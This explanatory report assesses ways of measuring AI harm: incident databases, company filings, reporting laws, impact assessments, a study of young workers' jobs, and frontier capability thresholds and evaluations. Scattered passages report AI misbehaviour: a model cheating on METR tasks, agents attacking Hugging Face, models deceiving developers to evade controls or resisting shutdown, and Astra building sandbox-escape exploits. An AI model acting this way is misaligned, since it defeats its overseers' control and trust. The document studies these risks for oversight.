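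Their explanation for the March 2022 date is doubtful. They write that the shift coincided with the mainstream release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. But both programs seem to have appeared on GitHub in 2023, a year or more later, and if so they cannot have caused the shift. The 2023 date fits the raw figures better, since recorded deepfake incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The earlier date appears only after the adjustments, which are based on GitHub stars. Stars show how many people bookmarked a program, not how many used it or how many fakes they made. The measure also leaves out commercial deepfake services.

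Abraham and colleagues also tested whether policies worked. Risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020. It stayed the same or rose after broad measures such as the EU's AI Act. They infer that policies work when they act on a platform that people have to pass through. That may be right, but governments also tend to pass laws when a problem is growing, so a rise in risk after a law passes doesn't show that the law failed.

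Others have drawn firmer conclusions from less evidence. In 2026 the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake-enabled fraud as a default business model, and four days later *The Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale.

### Disagreement over severity

A plain count of incidents gives equal weight to a chatbot's alleged part in a suicide and to software that misread graduates' names at a college ceremony. Weighting each incident by severity would help if raters agreed on the weights.

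At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two people classify each incident separately before peer review, using a scheme that the AI Incident Database publishes as *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. The scheme's page still warns readers to expect mistakes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reviewed more than 750 incidents and two classification schemes, and found that some kinds of incident are structurally ambiguous and that uncertainty about the facts is unavoidable. News reports often leave out how badly people were hurt, and in many cases the AI system's part in the harm is still an allegation. Even raters who agreed on every fact could disagree about severity, such as whether 8,000 wrongful bans are worse than one ruined bank account.

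In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, a 2026 study of company filings, two independent researchers, Chincholikar and Chawla, rated the severity of 307 incidents. They used CSET ratings for 40 incidents and their own criteria for the rest, which gave 42 severe incidents, 50 moderate and 215 limited. They did not have a second person rate the whole set, and they call the ratings indicative. If a second rater moved one in ten of the limited incidents up to severe, the number of severe incidents would grow by about half.

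The same study checked agreement on a more factual question, which company was responsible for an incident. A second coder who could not see the first answers agreed with them in 82.5% of cases, in a deliberately difficult sample of 80. Rating severity takes more judgement, so a reported rise in severe incidents deserves little weight unless two people rated them independently and published how often they agreed.

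### What companies tell their investors

Firms know about failures that reporters don't, so company reports might fill gaps in news coverage. Chincholikar and Chawla tested this for companies listed in the United States. They matched 307 of the 1,389 database incidents dated 2019–2026 to 21 companies. For each matched incident, they searched the reports that the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, over the following 12 months.

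Four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) were identifiable in the filings. Another three appeared only through a legal consequence such as a lawsuit. For 278 incidents, the companies discussed the same type of technology or harm in general terms but did not mention the event. To check their search, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the unreported incidents and found nothing they had missed.

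US companies generally have to tell investors about what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would consider important. Most AI incidents are too small to affect the share price of Alphabet or Meta, which together account for 167 of the 307, so the low figure is not evidence of concealment. A harm can be grave for its victim without being material to investors. The disclosures mostly concerned money and law, and included losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' Cruise. The study also left out 243 incidents involving private companies, which don't file these reports.

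Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, want companies to report AI risks in their existing filings, as they have had to report material cyberattacks since 2023. Investors would learn more, but the materiality test would still exclude most harms to individuals.

### What mandatory reporting adds

California's collision rule requires companies to report even the crashes that no journalist hears about, so the share reported is higher and doesn't depend on news coverage. The companies all use the same criteria, and they also report their mileage, so anyone can calculate a crash rate.

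Legislators in the EU, California and New York have written reporting duties for AI more generally.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's self-driving test rules | Every collision, plus yearly mileage | 10 days | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
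| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Since 2 August 2025 |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

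The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 is therefore unlikely to produce many reports before the end of 2027. The New York date comes from a 2026 article on the legal news site Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

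The incident-reporting provisions of the EU rules, SB 53 and RAISE don't require companies to publish how much people use their systems, so a regulator will have a better count of incidents than the media provide but won't be able to calculate a rate. The counts will also look alarming in the first years of any new rule. If companies report half of their incidents where the press used to catch a tenth, the count rises fivefold with no change in harm, so figures from before and after the rule aren't comparable.

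Most of these duties begin only after harm. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's frontier law covers harm from catastrophic risks, which it describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. Such events should be so rare that a regulator may go years without a report. Hopkins's advice from the process industries applies here, because he says that events have to happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. The California law also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has been hurt, when this happens outside a test designed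 to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Reporting duties also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. Staff at BP's Texas City refinery may have kept quiet about incidents because they feared the consequences, and a developer that faces lawsuits over each admitted failure has a similar motive. Abraham and colleagues suggest protecting firms from liability when they voluntarily report near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) also defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm. A wider definition makes the data more useful for prevention but makes reporting more work. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that when the Future Society, a non-profit, called for a national US incident database, some objected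 that broad requirements would be cumbersome.

### When an incident count can warn of later harm

An incident count can still be a leading indicator of later and larger losses, if it passes the three tests.

It could pass all of them for scams with cloned voices. The first cases cost a few families some money, and later ones use the same method on a larger scale. The early cases are therefore informative about the later ones, as overfilled towers were at Texas City. A bank that sees cases multiply can add a call-back check before it releases large payments. Abraham and colleagues' phases serve this purpose, since "rare occurrence" is meant as an early warning and "rapid expansion" as a call for controls.

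Incident databases give less useful warnings when reports arrive late. For self-driving cars, the average delay between event and report was 170 days. If a type of harm doubled every six months and every report came 170 days late, the true level would always be nearly twice what the database showed. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, which is soon enough to warn a bank or a platform.

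For a count of incidents to serve as a warning, somebody also has to be able to act on it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber could suspend its self-driving operations at once because it controlled the fleet. Nobody can recall a face-swapping program that thousands of people have already copied. A count of deepfake incidents can therefore give enough warning to a platform that removes videos, but too little to a government that wants to eliminate the software.

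An incident count cannot serve as a leading indicator of the first catastrophic event of its type. For example, an AI agent might one day shut down a country's power grid. If nothing like it has ever happened, the count for that type of incident will stay at zero until the blackout. Abraham and colleagues name their first phase "no evidenced occurrence" for this reason, and caution against reading it as evidence of absence.

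They also write that every serious incident "may have antecedents in lower severity incidents". As with Heinrich's triangle, this holds where small and large events develop in the same way. If agents had already caused brief outages at single substations, a rising count of those outages would be a warning. The thousands of scams, false citations and robotaxi collisions that fill the databases are a different kind of event, and their number could double or halve without any change in the risk to the grid.

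## Assessing impact on the people affected

Incident databases miss harms that no single person can recognise. A graduate who applies for fifty jobs and gets none can't tell whether employers have started giving junior work to AI, so there is no event for a journalist to report. To find a harm like this, somebody has to study the whole group it might affect.

People use "impact assessment" for two ways of assessing harm from AI systems. In one, officials or developers complete a form before they use a system, predicting whom it will affect and how badly. In the other, researchers measure what happened to people once a system was in use. The forms follow the example of environmental impact assessments, which planners complete before construction starts on a project such as a dam. Below, "impact assessment" means the form and "impact study" means the later measurement.

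### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they automate an administrative decision, such as who qualifies for a benefit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the version current as of May 2026, which departments complete in four steps.

1. It answers 65 questions about risk, which together carry up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 points and questions about the impact on people for 52. The other 62 cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The total is the raw impact score.
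2. It answers 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points, such as whom it consulted and how people can challenge a decision.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, which means 62 points, the department takes 15% off the raw score. Otherwise it takes off nothing.
4. It converts the result into a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

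Suppose a project has a raw score of 90, which is 53% and therefore Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and the project moves to Level II, but with 61 points it stays at Level III.

A system's impact level determines which protections the department must put in place. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that manages employment insurance work show a score of 30 on an earlier version of the form. That score put the system at Level I, which required no peer review or public notice. At Level II, a department needs peer review, basic bias testing and a way for staff to override the system.

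Departments complete the form when design begins and again before launch, and they publish the final version. They update it on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. An earlier edition had 51 risk and 34 mitigation questions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, so scores from different editions aren't comparable.

Two features of the scoring weaken it as a measure of harm. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which makes its project look safer. The impact questions also make up less than a third of the points, so a system with the maximum on all of them and zero on everything else would score 31% and land in Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but the level still measures a mixture of severity, data handling and project management.

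### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires an impact assessment but not a score. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before they first use a high-risk system, they must describe how, how long and how often they will use it. They must also identify the groups it is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to each, and describe the arrangements for human oversight and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must send the results to the national market surveillance authority.

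According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. So for now, evidence about how such assessments work in practice has to come from other forms of assessment.

Lawmakers kept Article 27 despite pressure to weaken or remove it, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). But they let organisations refer to the data protection impact assessments that EU privacy law already requires, and EDRi is concerned that this could narrow the Article 27 assessment to data protection. An assessment that narrow could miss, for example, a bank that handles an applicant's data carefully but refuses her loan unfairly.

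Canada's number is convenient for sorting many projects and attaching requirements to each, but Article 27's descriptions are more useful for checking later whether a prediction was right. A Level II rating is hard to prove wrong because it doesn't specify an outcome. A regulator can compare the claim "Applicants under 25 may be refused more often because they have short credit histories" with a year of loan decisions. An entry that only mentions "a risk of discrimination" would be as untestable as the Canadian level. How specific the entries are may depend largely on the official template, which the European Commission was still preparing when it proposed the Omnibus in 2025, according to a document from the Council of the EU.

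### How the forms perform in practice

Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort temporary visa applications by complexity. The algorithm can approve the eligibility part of an application, but only officers can refuse an application. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's assessment of this system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the algorithm makes only positive decisions, and the overall result was Level II. Only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long written answer, and the completed form has little detail on how the sorting affects what happens to an application.

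The researchers collected 3,227 posts, of which about 5% concerned these visas. One applicant had waited 270 days. Another wanted her parents to visit during her pregnancy, but one application for them had already been refused, and she feared that a second refusal would count against them. The posts are good evidence of a gap in the form, which gives little room to the effects of waiting, but they are weak evidence about the algorithm because Reddit users aren't a representative sample and the delays may have other causes. The department could check whether the sorting lengthened waits by comparing processing times for similar applications before and after it introduced the system.

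*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes a similar gap in the Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. The assessment contains little discussion of why the tool might have undesirable effects.

Impact assessment forms prompt people to think of harms they would otherwise overlook. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, had 38 students work in teams, each using one of three forms. The forms came from the Canadian government, Microsoft and the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. Each team assessed an imaginary video chatbot, which either interviewed job candidates or served any purpose its users chose. Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect.

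The students' new concerns matched what their forms asked about. All five students who added stereotyping to their lists had used the Microsoft form, and several who had used the US form began to worry about children, whom only that form mentioned. People are therefore likely to miss harms that a form doesn't ask about. The study had no comparison group that discussed the product without a form, so some of the change may have come from talking about it in class.

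One student complained that the answers could "vary a lot depending on who fills out" the form. Johnson and Heidari did not measure how much the answers vary, which would require several teams to assess the same system separately and compare results. Agreement matters particularly for a scored form, because near a boundary a few points can change the level and the protections that come with it.

Agreement among assessors does not show that their predictions will come true. Canada's rules require departments to monitor outcomes after launch, but a department can do that without revisiting its original assessment. Das and colleagues compared predictions with applicants' accounts but had no data on the outcomes themselves.

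### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

An impact study avoids the problem of vague predictions because it measures what happened. The difficulty is knowing what would have happened otherwise.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%. In the other three fifths, employment of people the same age grew by about 10%. The gap between the two is

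$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

so employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. This doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Total employment in the age group fell by 1.9%, and the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, not from more people leaving them. Older workers showed no comparable gap, which counts against explanations that would affect everyone in an occupation equally.

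Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and not as estimates of what AI caused. Several of their own checks support that caution:

- Compared with the least exposed fifth, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth grew 18 percentage points less. The difference halves to 9 points after an adjustment for the share of college graduates in each occupation. AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure.
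- Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic. Their relative position has fallen about 30 points since mid-2020, of which 13 only reversed the earlier gain.
- In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 points and could plausibly have been zero. In the ADP data for the same period it was 13.2.

### The rival explanation from remote work

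Beginners are harder to supervise and train from a distance, so firms that switched to remote work may have come to prefer experienced staff. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that studies of AI exposure can mistake this effect for an effect of AI, because the jobs that people can do from home are mostly the same jobs that language models can help with. The rank correlation between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI is 0.77, where 1 would mean that both put occupations in the same order.

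Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they examined AI exposure and remote-work exposure separately, each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025 for a large difference in exposure (two standard deviations). When they included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

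Temple University economist Joshua Mask also found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work and no consistent negative effects from AI exposure, according to the university's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026). The management scholar Peter Cappelli told Fortune (2026) that he was not convinced by Lambert and Schindler's paper because its measures of remote work were very indirect. That objection applies less to one of Lambert and Schindler's tests, which uses firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs and gives similar results.

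Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied with their own data. Adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work narrowed their gap only from 18 points to 15. AI exposure also still predicted a fall in junior hiring when they followed the other team's method as closely as they could. The teams define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the role, which may explain part of the disagreement.

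Young people have also lost ground in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Remote work doesn't easily explain this, although online banking may also be reducing demand for tellers. Based on the payroll evidence, remote work probably accounts for only part of the gap. The college adjustment makes a much larger difference and leaves the size of AI's contribution uncertain.

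### The comparison each claim needs

| Claim | Comparison group |
|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind | People of the same age in less exposed jobs |
| AI caused the gap | Jobs with the same scope for remote work, education and earlier trends, but less exposure to AI |
| Remote work caused the gap | Jobs with the same exposure to AI, but less scope for remote work |
| AI reduced the total number of young people in work | The same economy without AI |

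The payroll data support the claim that young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind, at least among the firms in the sample. It is harder to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, because few occupations have high exposure to one and low exposure to the other. Family therapists can often work remotely but have relatively little exposure to AI, while bank tellers have more exposure to AI but can seldom work remotely. Researchers could instead compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but a firm that already plans to hire fewer beginners may buy AI for that reason.

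Nobody can observe the same economy without AI, and less exposed jobs are an imperfect substitute because AI affects them too. Suppose that without AI, 100 young people would work in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed ones, but ten who would have become programmers work in warehouses instead. The exposed group falls to 90 and the other rises to 110, a gap of 18% although everyone still has a job. The real figures differ, since total employment of young people fell slightly while it grew in every older age group. But part of the 19% could reflect young people taking different jobs, which may still be a harm if those jobs are worse.

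### Harms with no known use or identifiable group

Both kinds of assessment depend on knowing who is affected. The Canadian form also needs a particular decision to assess, which is why Johnson and Heidari's students found it a poor fit for a chatbot whose users choose its purpose. A benefits office can list the people who will use its chatbot, but the company that built the underlying model can't list the users of every later application. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly because the abilities of frontier systems vary with prompts and tools.

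Harms spread thinly over many people can be measured only with large, detailed records. Across all ages, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%, against 6% overall, a difference that would attract little attention. Researchers found the problem when they looked separately at an age group that makes up less than a tenth of the sample. Even millions of records wouldn't help if AI affected everyone to a similar degree, for example by making people trust all news less, because there would be no unaffected group for comparison.

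An impact study can give early warning of delayed harms. Young people who aren't hired now won't be experienced workers in ten years, so a widening gap today could be a leading indicator of a later skills shortage. By the same measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. But to pass all three tests for a leading indicator, the finding has to point to an action that would help, and that depends on the cause. Better supervision of remote staff could bring back junior hiring if remote work is the cause, but it would do little if AI is doing the work that beginners used to do.

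An impact study, like an incident count, can measure a harm only after it has occurred. A department can use a form to consider an unprecedented harm beforehand, but only if the form includes a relevant question. The Canadian levels then set out what to do at each score.

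## Testing capabilities against thresholds before release

Developers can use capability tests to decide, before release, what protections a model needs. Some companies make part of that decision in advance by publishing a safety framework, a policy that sets levels of ability, called capability thresholds, at which the company must take stated protective measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve AI companies had published by then.

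### From a threat scenario to required safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example of how thresholds work. With cyberattacks as the risk, the company's staff go through seven steps:

1. They describe a threat scenario in which a model contributes to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. One such scenario is an attacker hacking into military or industrial systems.
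2. They identify the capability that would make the scenario feasible. Here it is the ability to find zero-days, software flaws that the software's makers don't know about, and turn them into working attacks.
3. They choose test tasks that stand in for the capability, such as writing an attack for a known flaw in a browser.
4. They try to get the best performance the model is capable of, which evaluators call elicitation. They use its strongest settings, the best supporting software available, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds.
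5. They compare the score with an early-warning level that they set beforehand. OpenAI calls this an "indicative threshold", and a score above it means that the model may have reached the capability threshold.
6. A group of senior staff weighs the scores and can ask for more evidence, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. It then advises OpenAI's leaders on whether the model has reached the threshold.
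7. If it has, the company must put the matching safeguards in place.

The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with its Claude Opus 5 model defines two of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Latest finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber "High" | Remove a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 |
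| OpenAI, cyber "Critical" | Find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a high-level goal | GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Terra in October |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons and use them | Anthropic assumes that Claude Opus 5 has this ability |
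| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Anthropic judges that Claude Opus 5 does not have this ability |

OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases a model with a High cyber rating. For a Critical rating, this requirement also applies during development, and the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

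OpenAI tracks a capability in this way only if it meets five criteria. For example, evaluators must be able to measure it, and the severe harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI left out persuasion because it decided that persuasion did not meet the criteria. A gradual loss of jobs for young people would not meet them either. OpenAI keeps a separate research list for abilities it doesn't yet know how to assess, such as a model copying itself and resisting shutdown. The procedure therefore covers dangers that somebody has already identified. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown dangers.

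Stelling and colleagues recommend that frameworks consist of if-then pairs. If a model's ability reaches a certain level, the measured effectiveness of the safeguards must reach a matching level, and if it doesn't, the company pauses. Existing frameworks are vaguer. Their median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The scores involve judgement, and they rate companies' promises rather than their behaviour. Even so, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has broken a vague promise.

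### The evidence for Astra's "Critical" rating

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the model had reached it.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the flaws or their solutions in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had been public only since the summer. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test it also found and used two zero-days, which are flaws the software's developer doesn't yet know about.

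Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days in well-defended software. They are weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" systems, as the threshold requires, since the expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, found that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A stricter reader of the threshold could have decided that Astra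 had not reached it. OpenAI's choice seems right, because the burden of unnecessary safeguards is small compared with the harm in the threat scenario.

After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating, it restarted its large paused training run, saying that new safety requirements were in place. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the update had begun. But *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026), published in late October, still used the definition of Critical from the framework's April 2025 version.

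### When a developer can only say "cannot rule out"

An easy test can rule a capability out. If a model can't answer basic questions about growing viruses, it probably can't guide someone through making one. Passing the same test shows much less, because the later steps may be far harder. Once a model passes all the available tests, evaluators call the tests saturated, and the developer can say only that it cannot rule the capability out.

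According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give people significant help towards biological weapons. It has treated later models the same way. The Claude Opus 5 card acknowledges that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has CB-1 abilities. Anthropic assumes that Opus 5 does, and protects it with filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can bypass them, and security against theft.

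Anthropic argues that a model's exact position relative to a threshold matters less when the protections are already in place. That is a sensible policy for one threshold, but it means not measuring how far a model is beyond CB-1, which affects how much damage would follow if someone got past the filters.

The higher threshold, CB-2, depends even more on judgement. On Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and on some slightly better. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was below CB-2 because it had judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold, and other evidence suggested that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model. But Anthropic had called its decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than those on earlier models. If that decision was wrong, the comparison gives little reassurance about Opus 5.

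MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, pointed out that the CB-2 decision depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. These studies are slow, and Anthropic may leave out the most demanding ones for models that are not its most capable. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a wider change in Anthropic's policy in February 2026, which put less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. This fits the evidence better, since a saturated test can't show whether a model has crossed one. It also makes it harder for outsiders to say in advance what finding would stop a release.

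### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no pass mark. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. Models usually succeed more often on tasks that take people a few minutes than on tasks that take a day. METR fits a curve to the results to find a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model's chance of success is 50%.

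One way to write such a curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the time horizon, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half. Suppose that a model has a horizon of four hours and that $k$ is 1. It would complete about 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The time is always the human's, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, and it may finish in minutes.

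The time horizon is useful because it has a natural scale, so a four-hour horizon can double, unlike a benchmark score of 59%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, found that the horizons of the best models had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a longer doubling time of about four months. It used the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, so the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing.

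Few of METR's tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR considers estimates above that length unreliable. If a model solves most of the tasks, its curve crosses 50% at a length where there is hardly any data. The estimate then depends on a few long tasks and the assumed shape of the curve.

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how large the resulting uncertainty can be. The model sometimes cheated, getting a good score without doing the task as intended. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how those runs were treated. The estimate is lower if cheated runs count as failures and higher if they count as successes. Either choice is defensible, depending on the question. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do a week of honest engineering should count cheating as failure, but someone worried about hacking has a reason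 to examine it more closely, since finding an unintended way past a check is part of the skill.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Many benchmarks test one skill at a time, but a real attack on a company's network requires many steps to succeed in sequence. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated network for practising attacks, on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model) completed it in six of ten.

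With only ten attempts each time, the true success rates could be very different from the observed 30% and 60%, so these results don't establish that the rate doubled in a month. The 95% confidence interval, a range of rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten, and from about 31% to 83% for six.

The intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so both checkpoints could have had the same rate, such as 45%. Two results can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little, but comparing these two directly also shows no clear difference. If the checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but these 20 attempts are weak evidence for it. The institute would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting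 a real increase from 30% to 60%.

However, one success is enough to refute an inability argument. The April result showed that a model could complete the full attack on this network, however uncertain its success rate. Ten failures in ten attempts would be much less conclusive, because the model could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, and an attacker can try more than ten times.

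Completion rates on long tests also give poor early warning. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 32 steps succeeds independently with the same probability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the whole attack in only about 3% of attempts. At 96.3% per step it would complete 30%, and at 98.4%, 60%. A model can therefore be very good at every step while its completion rate stays near zero, and then a small improvement raises the rate sharply. Counting how many steps a model gets through would show progress earlier than counting complete attacks.

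A practice network differs from a real company's network, where staff may notice the intruder and cut off access, or the attacker may never get a first foothold.

### How much warning an early-warning level gives

A capability test easily passes the first of the three tests for a leading indicator. Whether it leaves time to act depends on how far the early-warning level lies below the threshold and how quickly models improve. If a capability doubles at a steady pace, the time between the two is

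$$\text{warning time} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{threshold}}{\text{early-warning level}}\right)$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from the early-warning level to the threshold. If the level is a quarter of the threshold, that is two doublings.

| Early-warning level | Warning if capability doubles every 4 months | Warning if it doubles every 89 days |
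|---|---|---|
| Half of the threshold | 4 months | About 3 months |
| A quarter | 8 months | About 6 months |
| An eighth | 12 months | About 9 months |

These figures are upper limits, since several things shorten the warning time. For example, if a developer tests its models every three months, a model may cross the early-warning level just after a test, which would reduce eight months of warning to five.

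Weak elicitation also shortens the warning. Suppose testers with poor tools measure a horizon of eight hours, but the model could manage 16 with better ones. If the threshold is 32 hours, the model is one doubling away instead of two, and the warning falls from eight months to four. If the testers got only a quarter of the model's real performance, there would be no warning at all. OpenAI's framework allows for this by treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability. Users and attackers can keep improving their tools after release, so a model that tested below the threshold can cross it later without further training.

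A model that reaches one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds may already have reached the capability threshold. If the two levels are the same, the ratio in the formula is 1, its logarithm is 0 and there is no warning. OpenAI reduces this problem by starting work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and its High level also serves as an early warning for Critical. About seven months passed between its first High rating for cyber in February 2026 and Astra's Critical rating in September. OpenAI still had to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which suggests that seven months was not quite enough.

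The measurement also has to be reliable at the level that triggers the early warning. METR's estimates are unreliable above 16 hours, so an alert at a quarter of the threshold works only for thresholds up to 64 hours. If a developer set the threshold at a month of skilled work, or roughly 160 hours, the alert would have to go off at 40 hours, where METR has few tasks. The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times the lowest. That range covers more than four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling, which is longer than any of the warning times in the table.

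The formula assumes steady growth, but a new training method or better tools could bring several doublings at once. A developer that needs six months to build a safeguard should therefore set its early-warning level lower than the formula implies. The formula works best for showing when an early-warning level is clearly too high.

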